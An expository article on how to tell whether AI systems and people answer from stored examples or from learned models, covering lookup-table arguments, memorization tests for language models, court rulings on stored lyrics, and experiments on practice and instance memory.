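# Learning and retrieval in AI systems: how to tell them apart and find where learning takes place

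## Storing, modelling and the places where a system can change

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can give a correct answer by returning one it has stored or by working it out. The two can look the same from the outside. Researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science that builds programs from data instead of hand-written rules, have developed ways to tell them apart. Cognitive scientists have too, because the same question arises about people. A child who says that 7 × 8 is 56 may know how to multiply or may have only memorized the answer.

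Anyone judging a system has to answer two questions. The first is whether the system stored its answers or formed a way of producing them, which affects what it will do with a case that nobody has tried. The second is which part of the system changed when it improved, and when that change happened. The part that changed affects how long the improvement lasts and whom it reaches. Retraining a chatbot changes it for every user, while a fact that one user types into a conversation is usually lost when the conversation ends.

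*Retrieval* means answering by finding a stored item and returning it with little further computation. An *internal model* is a structure inside the system that represents how its inputs are produced or related, and that the system uses to answer. *Generalization* means performing correctly on inputs other than those the system learned from.

### Sums from a table and sums by carrying

A table of all sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99 has 100 × 100 = 10,000 entries. It gives the right result for 57 + 68 but has no entry for 100 + 1. The procedure children learn at school needs only the 100 sums of two single digits and a short instruction: add the rightmost column, write down the last digit, carry the rest to the next column, and repeat. It fits on a page and works for numbers of any length.

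In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, sitting in a room with a book and receiving lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to total. One version of the book gives the total for every possible list. It would need 10<sup>200</sup> entries, far more than there are atoms in the universe. Another version, no thicker than a pamphlet, contains instructions for looking up single-digit sums in a 10 × 10 table and combining them column by column. Levesque argues that a person who memorized the pamphlet would really be adding, even without having heard of addition, because the same instructions, with perhaps one more page, would handle a list of any length.

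The pamphlet also contains a table, and Levesque describes a variant whose table is the same size as the 10,000-entry one above. The person takes digits two at a time, in effect counting in base 100. To add 100 and 1, the person writes them as 01|00 and 00|01, looks up 00 + 01 and then 01 + 00, and reads off 0101, or 101. The table alone had no entry for 100 + 1, but with this procedure it can be used to find the right sum. Finding stored items inside a system is therefore not enough to tell whether it retrieves its answers. One also has to know what the system does with those items, and for what range of inputs the items and the procedure together work.

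A table that estimates its missing entries falls between storing and modelling. Suppose a table holds only the sums of multiples of ten from 0 to 100, which makes 121 entries, and estimates other sums by linear interpolation between the nearest entries. For 37 + 48, it starts from 30 + 40 = 70. It adds 7 for going seven tenths of the way to 40 + 40, and 8 for going eight tenths of the way to 30 + 50. The result is 85, which is correct but isn't stored in the table.

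This is interpolation, and it works perfectly here because sums grow evenly from one entry to the next. Squares don't grow evenly, so a table with 30² = 900 and 40² = 1,600 gives 1,390 for 37² instead of 1,369. The error grows past the last entry. Extending the line through 90² and 100² gives 38,500 for 250² instead of 62,500. An interpolating table generalizes by giving similar inputs similar answers, but only as well as its built-in assumption of even growth fits the subject.

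Much of the debate about present-day AI concerns this middle ground. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) say that language models, the systems behind chatbots, can copy long passages from their training text and can also blend patterns from it into new text. They say interpolation may explain part of that flexibility.

### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block extended the lookup table from arithmetic to conversation. He was arguing against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anyone says. That view grew out of the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which.

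Block imagined a team of programmers listing every hour-long typed conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. The judge types a sentence. The machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. The judge replies, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on until the hour is up. The machine's replies would be as good as the programmers could make them, but Block thought it would have "the intelligence of a toaster". Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had sketched the same idea in 1956 (Shieber, 2006, *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*), but Block developed it fully.

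Block concluded that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. The difference would lie in how they arrive at their replies. One of Block's comparisons is a chess player who faces two grandmasters at once and relays each one's moves to the other. The games are brilliant, but we learn nothing about the player from them. Block did not require an intelligent system to work as people do, and allowed that Martians with quite different mechanisms might think as well as anyone. Block claimed only that some ways of producing good behaviour do not make a system intelligent, and admitted to having no full account of what would be enough.

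An obvious objection is that the machine could not exist. Block estimates that there are about 10<sup>30</sup> grammatical English sentences of twenty words, of which perhaps 10<sup>15</sup> make sense. An hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, so there are about 10<sup>1500</sup> possible conversations. Block replies that the machine only needs to be logically possible, because the view he is attacking is about what the word "intelligence" means. That seems right about the word's meaning, but it helps less in judging an actual system, which must be physically possible.

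Shieber uses this limit to defend testing by behaviour. Each extra bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations that a complete table must cover. According to physical estimates, the universe can hold at most about 10<sup>120</sup> bits. Even if the limit were 10<sup>200</sup>, the figure Shieber rounds up to, the table could cover only about 670 bits of conversation. At roughly five bits per English word, that is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. A later calculation, which Shieber summarizes in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), also accounts for how much information space and time can transmit, and cuts the limit to a few seconds.

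Shieber also works out what a judge can infer from a sample. Suppose the judge draws 1,000 conversations at random from all possible ones, and the machine handles more than three quarters of them. If the machine could handle fewer than half of all possible conversations, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 10<sup>27</sup>. The argument is strong, but it depends on drawing evenly from everything anyone could say. Real questions cluster, so a table much too small to cover every possible conversation might still cover a great many of the ones people have.

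If a system cannot store a complete table, it must be doing something else to succeed widely. *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) reports an argument of this kind from critics of the philosopher John Searle. They said that if a compact and efficient program could converse as well as a person, explaining its compactness would require supposing that it contains representations of abstract concepts and capacities for learning and reasoning. The paper takes no position on whether such a program would be conscious. The more modest inference, that a small program that succeeds widely has some internal structure, does not depend on whether the program is conscious, and it applies equally to a program that adds.

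The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, doubts Block's verdict for a different reason. McDermott estimates that the table would need about 10<sup>17,500</sup> branching points, so no team could write it. But one could in principle convert a program that models a human mind into such a table mechanically. McDermott argues that we should then grant the table whatever mental states we grant the original program. Even if we reject that conclusion, the example shows that seeing a system look something up does not reveal how the entry got there, since the computation may have happened earlier and somewhere else.

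Millière and Buckner suggest treating Block's machine as the null hypothesis about language models, meaning the default explanation until evidence rules it out. If "lookup" means a complete table, the size argument already rules out this explanation for the system as a whole, but not for any particular answer. A model's training text may contain a tester's question and a good reply, so the tester has to examine answers case by case.

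### The parts of a system that can change

Block's machine never changes once the programmers have finished, but most current AI systems rely on neural networks, which get their abilities by changing. A *neural network* is a long sequence of simple arithmetic operations. It multiplies its input numbers by other numbers, called *weights*, adds up the products, and passes the sums through simple functions, repeating this over many layers to produce output numbers. During *training*, an optimization procedure changes the weights to reduce error on data. The usual procedure, *gradient descent*, works out how the error would change if each weight moved slightly, then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error.

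A network with two weights is enough to show this. It takes the numbers *a* and *b* and outputs *w*₁*a* + *w*₂*b*. If both weights start at 0.5 and the network is trained on 2 + 3 = 5, its first output is 2.5. One step of gradient descent on the squared error, with a step size of 0.01, raises the weights to 0.60 and 0.65 and the output to 3.15. If training keeps repeating this example, the output reaches 5 with the weights at about 0.885 and 1.077. The network then gets 2 + 3 right but gives roughly 89.5 for 100 + 1. If training uses many different sums instead, both weights settle at 1 and the network adds any two numbers, but testing it on 2 + 3 would not distinguish it from the first network.

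A *language model* is a much larger network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of one. Millière and Buckner note that OpenAI's GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics", and that the older GPT-3 handles 940 as one token but 941 as two, which helps to explain why such models have struggled with long sums. Developers first train the model on a very large body of text, adjusting its weights slightly after each wrong guess at the next token. This *pretraining* produces a *base model*. Developers then train it further, for instance on replies that people have ranked by quality, which is called *post-training*.

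A rough version of the size argument applies here too. The largest version of Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens of text, or about 29 tokens per weight. At five bits per word, that is roughly 100 bits of text for each weight, and a weight commonly takes up 16 bits. The weights therefore cannot hold a word-for-word copy of all the training text, but they have ample room for copies of some of it.

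*Inference* is running the trained network on an input to get an output. The weights normally stay fixed during inference, but the context, activations and cache can change. The *context* is the text or other input available to the network while it produces its current output, such as instructions, examples, documents and the conversation so far. *Activations* are the intermediate numbers that the network computes from the context to produce its output. Language models usually keep some of the activations for earlier tokens in a *cache* to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

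Many systems also have an *external memory* of documents, notes or code stored outside the network, which the system adds to the context when it needs them. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds passages related to the user's question and adds them to the context, and the model then writes its reply. "Retrieval" here refers to the search. The model may simply copy from the passages, or it may do a good deal of computation with them.

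| Part | What can change | When | How long the change lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers behind every output | Pretraining, post-training, or updates after release | Until further training alters them |
| Context | Instructions, examples, documents, conversation | During use | Until the text drops out of the context |
| Activations and cache | Intermediate results for the current context | At each token | Usually until the request or conversation ends |
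| External memory | Notes, documents, code | Whenever a person or the system edits it | Until someone deletes or replaces the item |

Suppose an assistant cannot give a library's opening hours on Monday but can on Tuesday. The developer may have retrained the model overnight, the user may have pasted the timetable into the conversation, or the assistant may have saved a note on Monday that its software loaded on Tuesday. The reply would read the same in each case. To find out which change was responsible, a tester has to clear the conversation, remove the note or restore the earlier weights, and then ask again.

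### Learning as improvement with experience

All of these changes raise the question of what should count as learning. Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook describes learning as improving with experience at some task, such as playing checkers. In his formal definition, which the course page *Definitions of Machine Learning* reproduces, a program learns from experience *E* if its performance at a class of tasks *T*, as measured by *P*, improves with *E*.

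Mitchell's definition doesn't require a rule or a model. If a program's addition table has a blank at 57 + 68, and someone supplies the answer, 125, the program can write it in and get one more sum right from then on. By this definition the program has learned, which fits ordinary usage, since we say that people learn telephone numbers. Herbert Simon's 1983 definition, which Maclin quotes alongside Mitchell's in the lecture notes *Machine Learning*, covers changes that let a system do better next time at the same task, such as filling in the blank, or at other tasks from the same population, such as acquiring the procedure for carrying.

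The contrast is therefore between two products of learning, a stored answer and a structure that yields answers, so a system that "only memorized" has still learned. A structure that yields answers need not come from learning, since a programmer can write the carrying procedure directly. Whether a system has learned also depends on the choice of *T*. Filling in the blank improves performance at adding numbers below 100 but not at adding numbers above 1,000, so any claim that a system has learned something should specify the tasks. Timing can further complicate the contrast, because some methods store examples unchanged and generalize only when a question arrives.

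### The order of the tests

The simplest explanation for a system's answer is that it, or a close copy of it, was in the training data, so it makes sense to check that first. If a search finds no copy, the next step is to test the system on new cases where repeating a stored answer, or interpolating between stored answers, would give the wrong result. Success on these cases suggests that the system has an internal model but doesn't show what that model is. To find out, researchers look inside the network and alter what they find there.

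Finding where a system changed requires different experiments. A *freeze test* prevents one component from changing and measures how much less the system improves. A *reset test* returns one component to its earlier state and measures how much of the improvement disappears. Narrower comparisons then address disputes about where or when learning happened: whether a model learns a new task from examples in its prompt or retrieves one it already learned, how knowledge in the weights differs from information in the context, and whether a skill comes from pretraining or later training. Systems that keep changing after release come last because they can combine all of these.

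## Checking whether an answer was stored during training

The easiest way to check whether a model stored a correct answer it gave is to search its training data. The next easiest is to give the model the opening words of a text and see whether it produces the rest. Neither check shows that training on the text affected the model. To find that out, researchers train some models with the text and others without it, or use measures that approximate this comparison with less computation. All of these are tests for *memorization*, meaning information that a system holds about particular training examples beyond what general regularities would supply.

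### Searching the training data

Searching a model's training data requires access to it, and most developers keep theirs private, including many who publish their models' weights. The Allen Institute for AI publishes both the weights and the training data for its OLMo models. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that compares a model's reply with all 4.6 trillion tokens of its training data and highlights the passages that occur there word for word. This takes about 4.5 seconds for a reply of about 450 tokens.

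The tool is fast because its developers sorted the data in advance. Their index lists every position in the training data, ordered by the text that follows it, much as a dictionary orders words. To find the longest match starting at a given token of the reply, the tool looks up where the text from that token onward would fall in the list and checks the entries on either side, one of which must be the longest match. It repeats this for every token and keeps the longest and most unusual matches.

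In one case, OLMo correctly solved a problem from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The tool found one line of the model's working verbatim in the post-training data, a calculation that there are 210 ways to choose 4 things from 10. The model may have copied the line, but the calculation is standard, so the model may also have done it itself. Liu and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of an output.

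Short matches are even weaker evidence, because a short answer can easily turn up in a very large body of text without the model having learned it from there. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, took 2,000 everyday English sentences written by volunteers and found 826 of them in the roughly 6 trillion tokens of OLMo 3's pretraining data, though some may be there because the volunteers' collection is on the web.

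A tester should also look for near-copies, because a search for the whole text would miss a version with one number changed or a comma left out. The usual method is to search for shorter runs of shared text. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI counted a shared run of 50 characters as an overlap for GPT-4, and that Meta used eight tokens for Llama 3. Searching for shorter runs finds more near-copies but also more coincidental matches.

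### Completing a text from its opening words

A tester who has a text but not the training data can still give the model the opening and compare its continuation with the rest of the text. Researchers call this an extraction test or a prefix attack. Barmina and colleagues gave three open models the first 50 tokens of 1,000 training documents and sampled ten continuations per document from each model. Between 0.14% and 0.52% of the continuations were at least 50 tokens long and appeared in full in a training document. When the prompts were ordinary sentences that did not occur in the training data, the figure was at most 0.03%.

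The test therefore brings out text that a model seldom reproduces when someone types an ordinary sentence. But in three of the four combinations of model and dataset, models given no prompt or a single common word reproduced about as much training text as they did from real openings, or more. Most of this was licences, code and templates that occur many times in the data.

A model that fails to complete a text may still have memorized something about it. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) found cases in which a model completed none of its training passages but predicted them much better than other text. A simple cutoff on prediction quality could separate the two groups with a score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

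Successful extraction is also hard to interpret. One of Morris and colleagues' examples is the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?", whose answer is 1267650600228229401496703205376. If this question and answer are in the training data, a model that produces all 31 digits passes the extraction test. But a model that can multiply would produce the same digits even if it had never seen them. Common phrases raise a similar problem. Almost any language model will continue "We apologize for any" with "inconvenience", and this can't be traced to any particular document.

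Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues measured how often a model can complete a sequence that has no exact copy in its training data. They trained models on 33.6 billion tokens of web text and looked for 50-token sequences whose second half the model produced exactly when given the first. A model with 1.6 billion weights completed about 152,000 of them. They then deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences, depending on its size.

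The main reason was that near-copies had survived the deletion. When the researchers also removed every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with a sequence, about 1% remained, mostly patterns that anyone could continue, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found no sequence that required a more creative kind of generalization to complete. Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, repeated the experiment with another model, which completed 74.4% of the test sequences although none had appeared verbatim in its training data.

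It helps to run the same test on similar text the model has never seen. If a model completes 3% of its training passages and 3% of the unseen ones, the completions are not evidence of memorization. Morris and colleagues made this comparison on web text with duplicates removed. As they enlarged the training set, the completion rate for training passages fell until it was almost exactly the rate for unseen passages, so generalization was enough to explain the remaining completions.

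### Training with and without the example

The most direct test is to remove a text from the training data, train again, and see what changes. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, turned this into a score for a training example *x*:

mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*)

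Performance here is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens. Suppose that models trained with a rare passage get 0.90 of its tokens right, and models trained without it get 0.20. The passage scores 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70, so most of the models' success depends on having seen it. If models trained with a stock phrase get 0.90 right and models trained without that example of it get 0.88, the phrase scores only 0.02. An extraction test could easily give the same result for both.

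Retraining separately for each document would be impractical with millions of documents. Zhang and colleagues instead trained 400 small models on each of three datasets of about two million documents, giving each model a random quarter of the dataset. Each document was therefore in the training data of about 100 models and missing from that of about 300, so they could use the same 400 models to score every document in that dataset.

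Unusual text scored highest. An announcement in all capital letters scored 0.65 and a soup recipe 0.58, while a news report about a student's suspension scored 0.28. Two reports on stock options, identical apart from details such as company names, dates and prices, scored about 0.04 because the models could learn the template from other copies. Some very difficult texts also scored low because even models trained on them predicted them badly.

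The stock-option reports show that a low score is easy to misread. If the words of a song are on a thousand web pages, removing one page makes almost no difference, so that page will score close to zero even if the model has memorized the whole song. Because the score measures the effect of one document, researchers have to remove every document that contains a particular answer to find out whether the model stored it.

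*A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) proposed a test that needs less computation and no retraining. It splits a passage into an opening *p* and an ending *s*, and counts the passage as memorized only if two quantities exceed chosen cutoffs. The first is *P*(*s* | *p*), the probability the model gives the ending after its own opening. The second is the ratio *P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*), where *P*(*s*) is the average probability of the same ending after openings drawn at random from the training data.

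Suppose a model gives an ending a probability of 0.30 after its own opening. If its average probability after random openings is 0.10, the ratio is 3, and the ending is common across openings. If the average is 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000, and the ending is specific to that opening. Among the passages Tiwari and colleagues tested, one that ends with the name of the Watergate prosecutor Leon Jaworski scored 3.0, and one that ends with the name of a computer power supply, the Corsair Gold AX850, scored 1,560.

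Tiwari and colleagues compared this ratio with Zhang and colleagues' score by choosing 50 passages and retraining a small model without each one in turn. The two measures had a correlation of 0.71. Tiwari and colleagues then applied the new test to the largest models they had in two open families, Llama and OPT. Between 55% and 90% of the passages that a completion test would label as memorized failed the new test. About 40% also failed in a separate set of passages that each occur only once in the training data.

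These percentages depend on the cutoff for the ratio, which the researchers set separately for each model using endings known to be easy to predict. The test filters out endings that are common everywhere, but not endings that the model works out from the opening. A model that calculates the digits of 2<sup>100</sup> would assign them a very high probability after the question and an extremely low one after a random passage, so the ratio would be huge and the test would count the answer as memorized. The test is therefore better suited to names and prose than to problems with a computable answer.

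Another substitute for retraining is to change the input slightly and see how sharply performance drops, on the theory that a stored answer depends on the exact wording. Like several other tests, this one needs no training data. Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, applied it to eight models that write and analyse computer code. They reworded the task or renamed variables more heavily at each step, and scored each model on its largest drop in performance from one step to the next. They used 19 sets of test problems and took unusually high scores as a sign of memorization.

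StarCoder scored about 0.8 on APPS, a set of programming problems, far above the other models. Its developers had included APPS in its training data, so the test seems to have detected real exposure. But they had also included the CodeContests problems, for which Djiré and colleagues report no such jump. The models scored surprisingly low on two sets that researchers had long suspected of leaking into training data. All of them scored below 0.1 on CVEFixes, a collection of security flaws and their repairs. On Defects4J, a collection of bugs from real Java programs, they scored 0.2 to 0.4, compared with 0.5 to 0.8 on other repair tasks.

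Djiré and colleagues take this as a sign that the models learned to handle these kinds of problems instead of memorizing them. But they also suggest that a model trained on a problem many times may handle small changes to it while still using the stored answer. A high score is also ambiguous, because a model that never learned a task can fail when the wording changes. The study cannot rule out either explanation because little information was available about what most of the models were trained on.

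### Measuring memorization in bits

The tests so far check whether a model memorized something. Morris and colleagues measure how much it memorized, using the connection between prediction and compression. The better a model predicts a text, the less information someone with the model needs to reconstruct it. A text to which the model gives probability *p* takes about −log₂ *p* bits, so a text with probability 1/8 takes 3 bits.

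Some of this saving comes from general knowledge, which is what developers want a model to acquire. To separate it out, Morris and colleagues use a second model as a reference for what one could predict without having memorized the text. They count only the further saving that the trained model makes possible, and call it *unintended memorization*:

unintended memorization of *x* = −log₂ *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*) + log₂ max{*p*<sub>model</sub>(*x*), *p*<sub>ref</sub>(*x*)}

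The first term is the length of the text in bits using the reference model alone. The second term, which is subtracted from the first, is the length using whichever of the two models predicts the text better. If a rare passage takes 200 bits with the reference model and 60 with the trained model, the trained model has memorized 140 bits of it. The 31 digits of 2<sup>100</sup> would take about 103 bits if each digit had to be guessed. With a reference model that can multiply, they take almost none, so the trained model can have memorized almost none of that information.

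To measure how much a model can hold, the researchers trained models on random strings of 64 tokens, each chosen independently at random from 2,048 possibilities. Since 2,048 = 2<sup>11</sup>, each token carries 11 bits and a 64-token string carries 704 bits. The strings have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in predicting them must come from memorization. The models had between 100,000 and 20 million *parameters*, as weights are usually called when describing a model's size.

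Models with enough capacity memorized small datasets completely. With larger datasets, the total number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters stopped at about 25.1 million bits, equal to the information in 36,000 of the strings. Across the models, the maximum was roughly proportional to size, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. The measured maximum is a lower bound on capacity, because a better training procedure might store more.

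For a model with 8 billion parameters, this gives 8 billion × 3.6 = 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. Developers have trained models of this size on 15 trillion tokens. At five bits per English word and about three words to every four tokens, those tokens hold roughly 7 terabytes of information, the same size Morris and colleagues give for such a dataset. This is nearly 2,000 times the model's capacity, so the model can store only about 0.002 bits per training token.

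As with Llama 2, the data is far too large for the model to have stored all of it word for word. The figure of 3.6 bits per weight comes from models hundreds of times smaller, but even at 16 bits per weight, the data would be more than 400 times what the model could store.

But the calculation can't show whether a particular answer was stored. At five bits per word, 3.6 gigabytes is enough for nearly 6 billion words, or more than 50,000 books of 100,000 words each. A model needs much of that capacity for other things, but it need not divide the rest evenly among its training texts. It may memorize some texts in full while retaining nothing specific about most of them.

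Average results don't show this unevenness. One way to test whether a text was in the training data is to measure how well the model predicts it. Morris and colleagues also fitted a formula for how accurate this test is. For models trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter, the formula predicts that the test does no better than guessing on an average text. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on almost 1,900 tokens per parameter. This prediction applies to typical web pages that appear once, and a famous poem that appears on thousands of pages could be very different.

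### Two courts on whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached opposite conclusions about whether a trained model contains copies of the works used to train it. In the Munich case, GEMA, a German society that manages musicians' copyrights, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs. Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich* explains that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost exactly when asked for them by song title. OpenAI argued that its models store statistical patterns, not specific texts, and that users' prompts are responsible for the output.

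The court ruled largely for GEMA on 11 November. Mondaq's *AI Training Meets Copyright Law* reports that the court held that lyrics fixed in a model's parameters count as a reproduction, even if they are stored as probability values. The copyright exception for text and data mining did not protect OpenAI, because the court read it as covering temporary analysis and not lasting copies. GEMA did not have to show where in the model the lyrics were. Intellepedia's *When Chatbots Sing Songs AI Outputs and Copyright Liability* reports that the court accepted comparing the output with the original as a way to establish memorization.

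OpenAI has appealed the ruling. According to Deutschlandfunk's *Rechtsstreit* (2026), the company argues that the court misunderstood how models work, because they do not keep copies of their training data that someone could retrieve.

In *Getty v Stability AI*, the London court held that the image generator Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs used to train it. In July 2026, the Munich court ordered the music generator Suno to pay damages, as Rath (2026) reported in *Klage der Gema*. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court compared Suno's model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also keep a recognizable work while losing some detail, and directly contradicted the London ruling.

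The evidence in the OpenAI case was essentially an extraction test, and it was stronger than usual because both sides agreed that the lyrics had been in the training data, the prompts contained little more than a title, and the output was too long and too close to the original to be a coincidence. Storing the lyrics would also take little of the model's capacity. At five bits per word, a 300-word song carries about 1,500 bits, which would fill about 420 parameters at 3.6 bits per parameter. The court can be right that the model stored these nine songs even if OpenAI is right that models do not store their training data in general.

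### Paraphrases, retraining and the choice of reference

A model can learn an answer from text that doesn't contain the words a tester searches for. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues demonstrated this with passages of about 250 tokens that were too recent to be in existing models' training data, including an excerpt from a news article about the sprinter Noah Lyles. For each passage, they created up to 2,000 garbled versions, for instance by replacing some tokens with random ones or switching letters between capitals and lower case. None shared a long run of tokens with the original.

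Even a model with only 0.5 billion parameters could produce a social media post exactly after further training on versions of it in which half the tokens were random. A search of those versions for long runs of the original text would have found nothing. The researchers altered the post deliberately, but careless transcriptions and partial quotations can have a similar effect. Paraphrases and translations are even harder to find because they may share no run of words with the original.

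Paraphrases also distort the comparison between models trained with and without a text. Suppose researchers delete a puzzle and its solution from the training data but miss a discussion of the same solution on another site. The model trained without the puzzle will still solve it, so the two models will differ little and a stored answer will look like generalization. This error is more likely for questions that people have discussed widely.

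Retraining is also too expensive for most questions about large models. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the cost by running ten experiments in a single training run. They altered 1.8% of the 210 billion tokens used to train an OLMo model to include material for all ten experiments, then compared the model with a matching one trained without that material. In one experiment, they added test questions with their answers. The model's score rose by about one percentage point on questions that appeared four times and by 19 points on questions that appeared 144 times.

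The ten experiments barely affected one another, which makes it reasonable to combine them. But researchers have to decide what to plant before training begins, so the method cannot show whether a finished commercial model memorized a particular answer. *Memory Dial* (Zhang and Emami, 2026) has the same limitation. It trains otherwise identical models under different amounts of pressure to memorize. As the pressure increased, accuracy rose on test questions that the researchers had added to the training data and stayed about the same on the rest. A score can therefore improve through memorization with no improvement on new questions.

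Measuring memorization in bits avoids repeated retraining, but the result depends on the reference model. If the reference cannot multiply, it will predict the digits of 2<sup>100</sup> little better than chance, and a model that calculates them will appear to have memorized about 103 bits. If the reference has memorized a text, the measurement will not count the trained model's memorization of the same text. This second error is a real possibility in Morris and colleagues' experiments on ordinary text, because the reference was trained on a larger dataset that included the smaller model's training data.

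*Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) avoids the problem by using an invented language whose rules are known exactly. The language has 60 words in six categories of ten, and its grammar allows 2 million different six-word strings, all equally likely. Picking out one of them takes log₂ 2,000,000 ≈ 20.93 bits. A model that has learned the grammar perfectly and memorized nothing needs exactly that many bits for every string. If a model needs fewer bits for a string in its training data, it must have memorized something about that string.

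Early in training, all three of their models approached 20.93 bits on both familiar and new strings. The researchers take this as evidence against Morris and colleagues' view that models memorize first and generalize later. The smallest model stayed near 20.93 bits. With much longer training, the largest fell well below it on familiar strings and became worse at predicting new ones. Ordinary language has no such known baseline, so the reference has to be another trained model, and someone has to establish what that model memorized.

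## Testing on new cases, in people and in machines

Psychologists were testing people on new cases long before anyone tested language models this way. They have a large advantage because they can decide what their subjects practise and count how often.

### Counting first and remembering later

In *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (1988), the psychologist Gordon Logan proposed a theory of how a slow, deliberate task becomes quick and effortless. In this theory, people start with a method that works on any case, as children do when they add by counting. Each time they solve a problem, they store a separate memory of it, called an *instance*. When the same problem comes up again, the method and the stored instances race, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer. People can get faster even if the method doesn't, because as instances accumulate, one is increasingly likely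 to come to mind before the method finishes.

Suppose that recalling one instance takes anywhere from 0 to 2 seconds, with all times equally likely. With a single instance the average wait is 1 second. With three instances the fastest arrives after 0.5 seconds on average, and with nine after 0.2 seconds. Each additional instance helps, but by less than the one before. Practice has this effect in nearly every task, from rolling cigars to proving geometry theorems, and psychologists describe it with a *power law*:

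*T* = *a* + *bN*<sup>−*c*</sup>

Here *T* is the time the task takes after *N* rounds of practice, *a* is the shortest time possible, *b* is the amount a person can gain, and *c* is the rate of learning.

Logan needed a task that adults had not already memorized, so that he could watch them change from counting to remembering. In *alphabet arithmetic*, people judge whether equations such as A + 2 = C are true. Beginners count through the alphabet, and each extra step adds 400 to 500 milliseconds. Each subject practised ten letters, either A to J or K to T, with the numbers 2 to 5. This made 80 problems, including true and false versions, and each subject saw every problem 72 times over 12 sessions. For true equations with the number 2, the fitted curve for response time is 384 + 2,052 × *N*<sup>−0.317</sup> milliseconds, where *N* is the number of times the subject has seen the problem. That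 gives 2.4 seconds on the first encounter, 1.4 on the tenth and 0.9 on the last.

By the twelfth session, adding 5 took hardly longer than adding 2, so the subjects had apparently stopped counting. In the thirteenth session they switched to letters they had not practised. They became much slower, and each counting step again added about 400 milliseconds. If practice had made them better at counting through the alphabet in general, the improvement should have carried over. The new letters can't simply have been harder, because subjects trained on A to J switched to K to T and the others did the reverse.

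Two recent studies repeated the test on paper. Marinelli, Angelelli and colleagues (2021), in *Ability to Consolidate Instances as a Proxy for the Association Among Reading*, gave Italian fifth-graders sheets of 36 letters and asked them to write, next to each one, the letter two places later in the alphabet. The first 20 sheets used the same six letters, and the next two used six new ones. The researchers tested 137 children and analysed the results of 125. On average, the children took 141 seconds on the first sheet, 47 on the twentieth and 122 on the first sheet of new letters. Only about a fifth of the improvement, 19 of 94 seconds, carried over to the new letters. The children still made errors on only about 3% of the new letters, so they had not lost the rule.

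Marinelli, Nardacchione and colleagues (2025), in *Impaired instance acquisition as a cause of the comorbidity of learning disorders*, gave the same sheets to 143 university students with typical development and 59 with learning disorders such as dyslexia. Averaged over the two groups, times fell from 127 to 54 seconds with practice and rose to 102 seconds on new letters, so about a third of the gain carried over. Both studies left out people whose times fitted the power law badly, which makes the good fit of the rest less impressive. The slowdown on new letters seems too large for those exclusions to explain much of it.

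Getting faster with practice is weaker evidence of retrieval than slowing down on new items. Speelman and Shadbolt (2018), in *The role of awareness of repetition during the development of automaticity*, had 34 adults count the same six patterns of 6 to 11 dots 90 times each. At first each extra dot added 230 milliseconds to the response time, but by the third of five phases it added only 66. The subjects may have come to recognize the patterns or become quicker at counting, and the experiment included no new patterns that could distinguish these explanations. Thevenot and Barrouillet (2020), in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory*, defend the possibility that adults solve even sums like 3 + 2 by counting, but so quickly that they seem to recall the answer.

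The details of Logan's race are also in dispute. Timothy Rickard, using similar made-up arithmetic, found that the power law held separately for the answers people computed and the answers they remembered, but not for the two combined. Logan's theory does not predict this. But like Logan, Rickard found that people had switched completely to memory by about the sixtieth encounter with a problem, and that they had learned little that helped with other problems.

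The fifth-graders had both a stored answer for the letter A and a rule that worked for every letter. So showing that someone retrieved an answer does not show that they could not have worked it out.

### New cases answered from stored examples

Memories of A + 2 don't help with K + 2, because the answers to neighbouring problems have nothing useful in common. In many other tasks, similar cases have similar answers, so stored examples can be enough to handle new cases, as they were for the interpolating table of sums.

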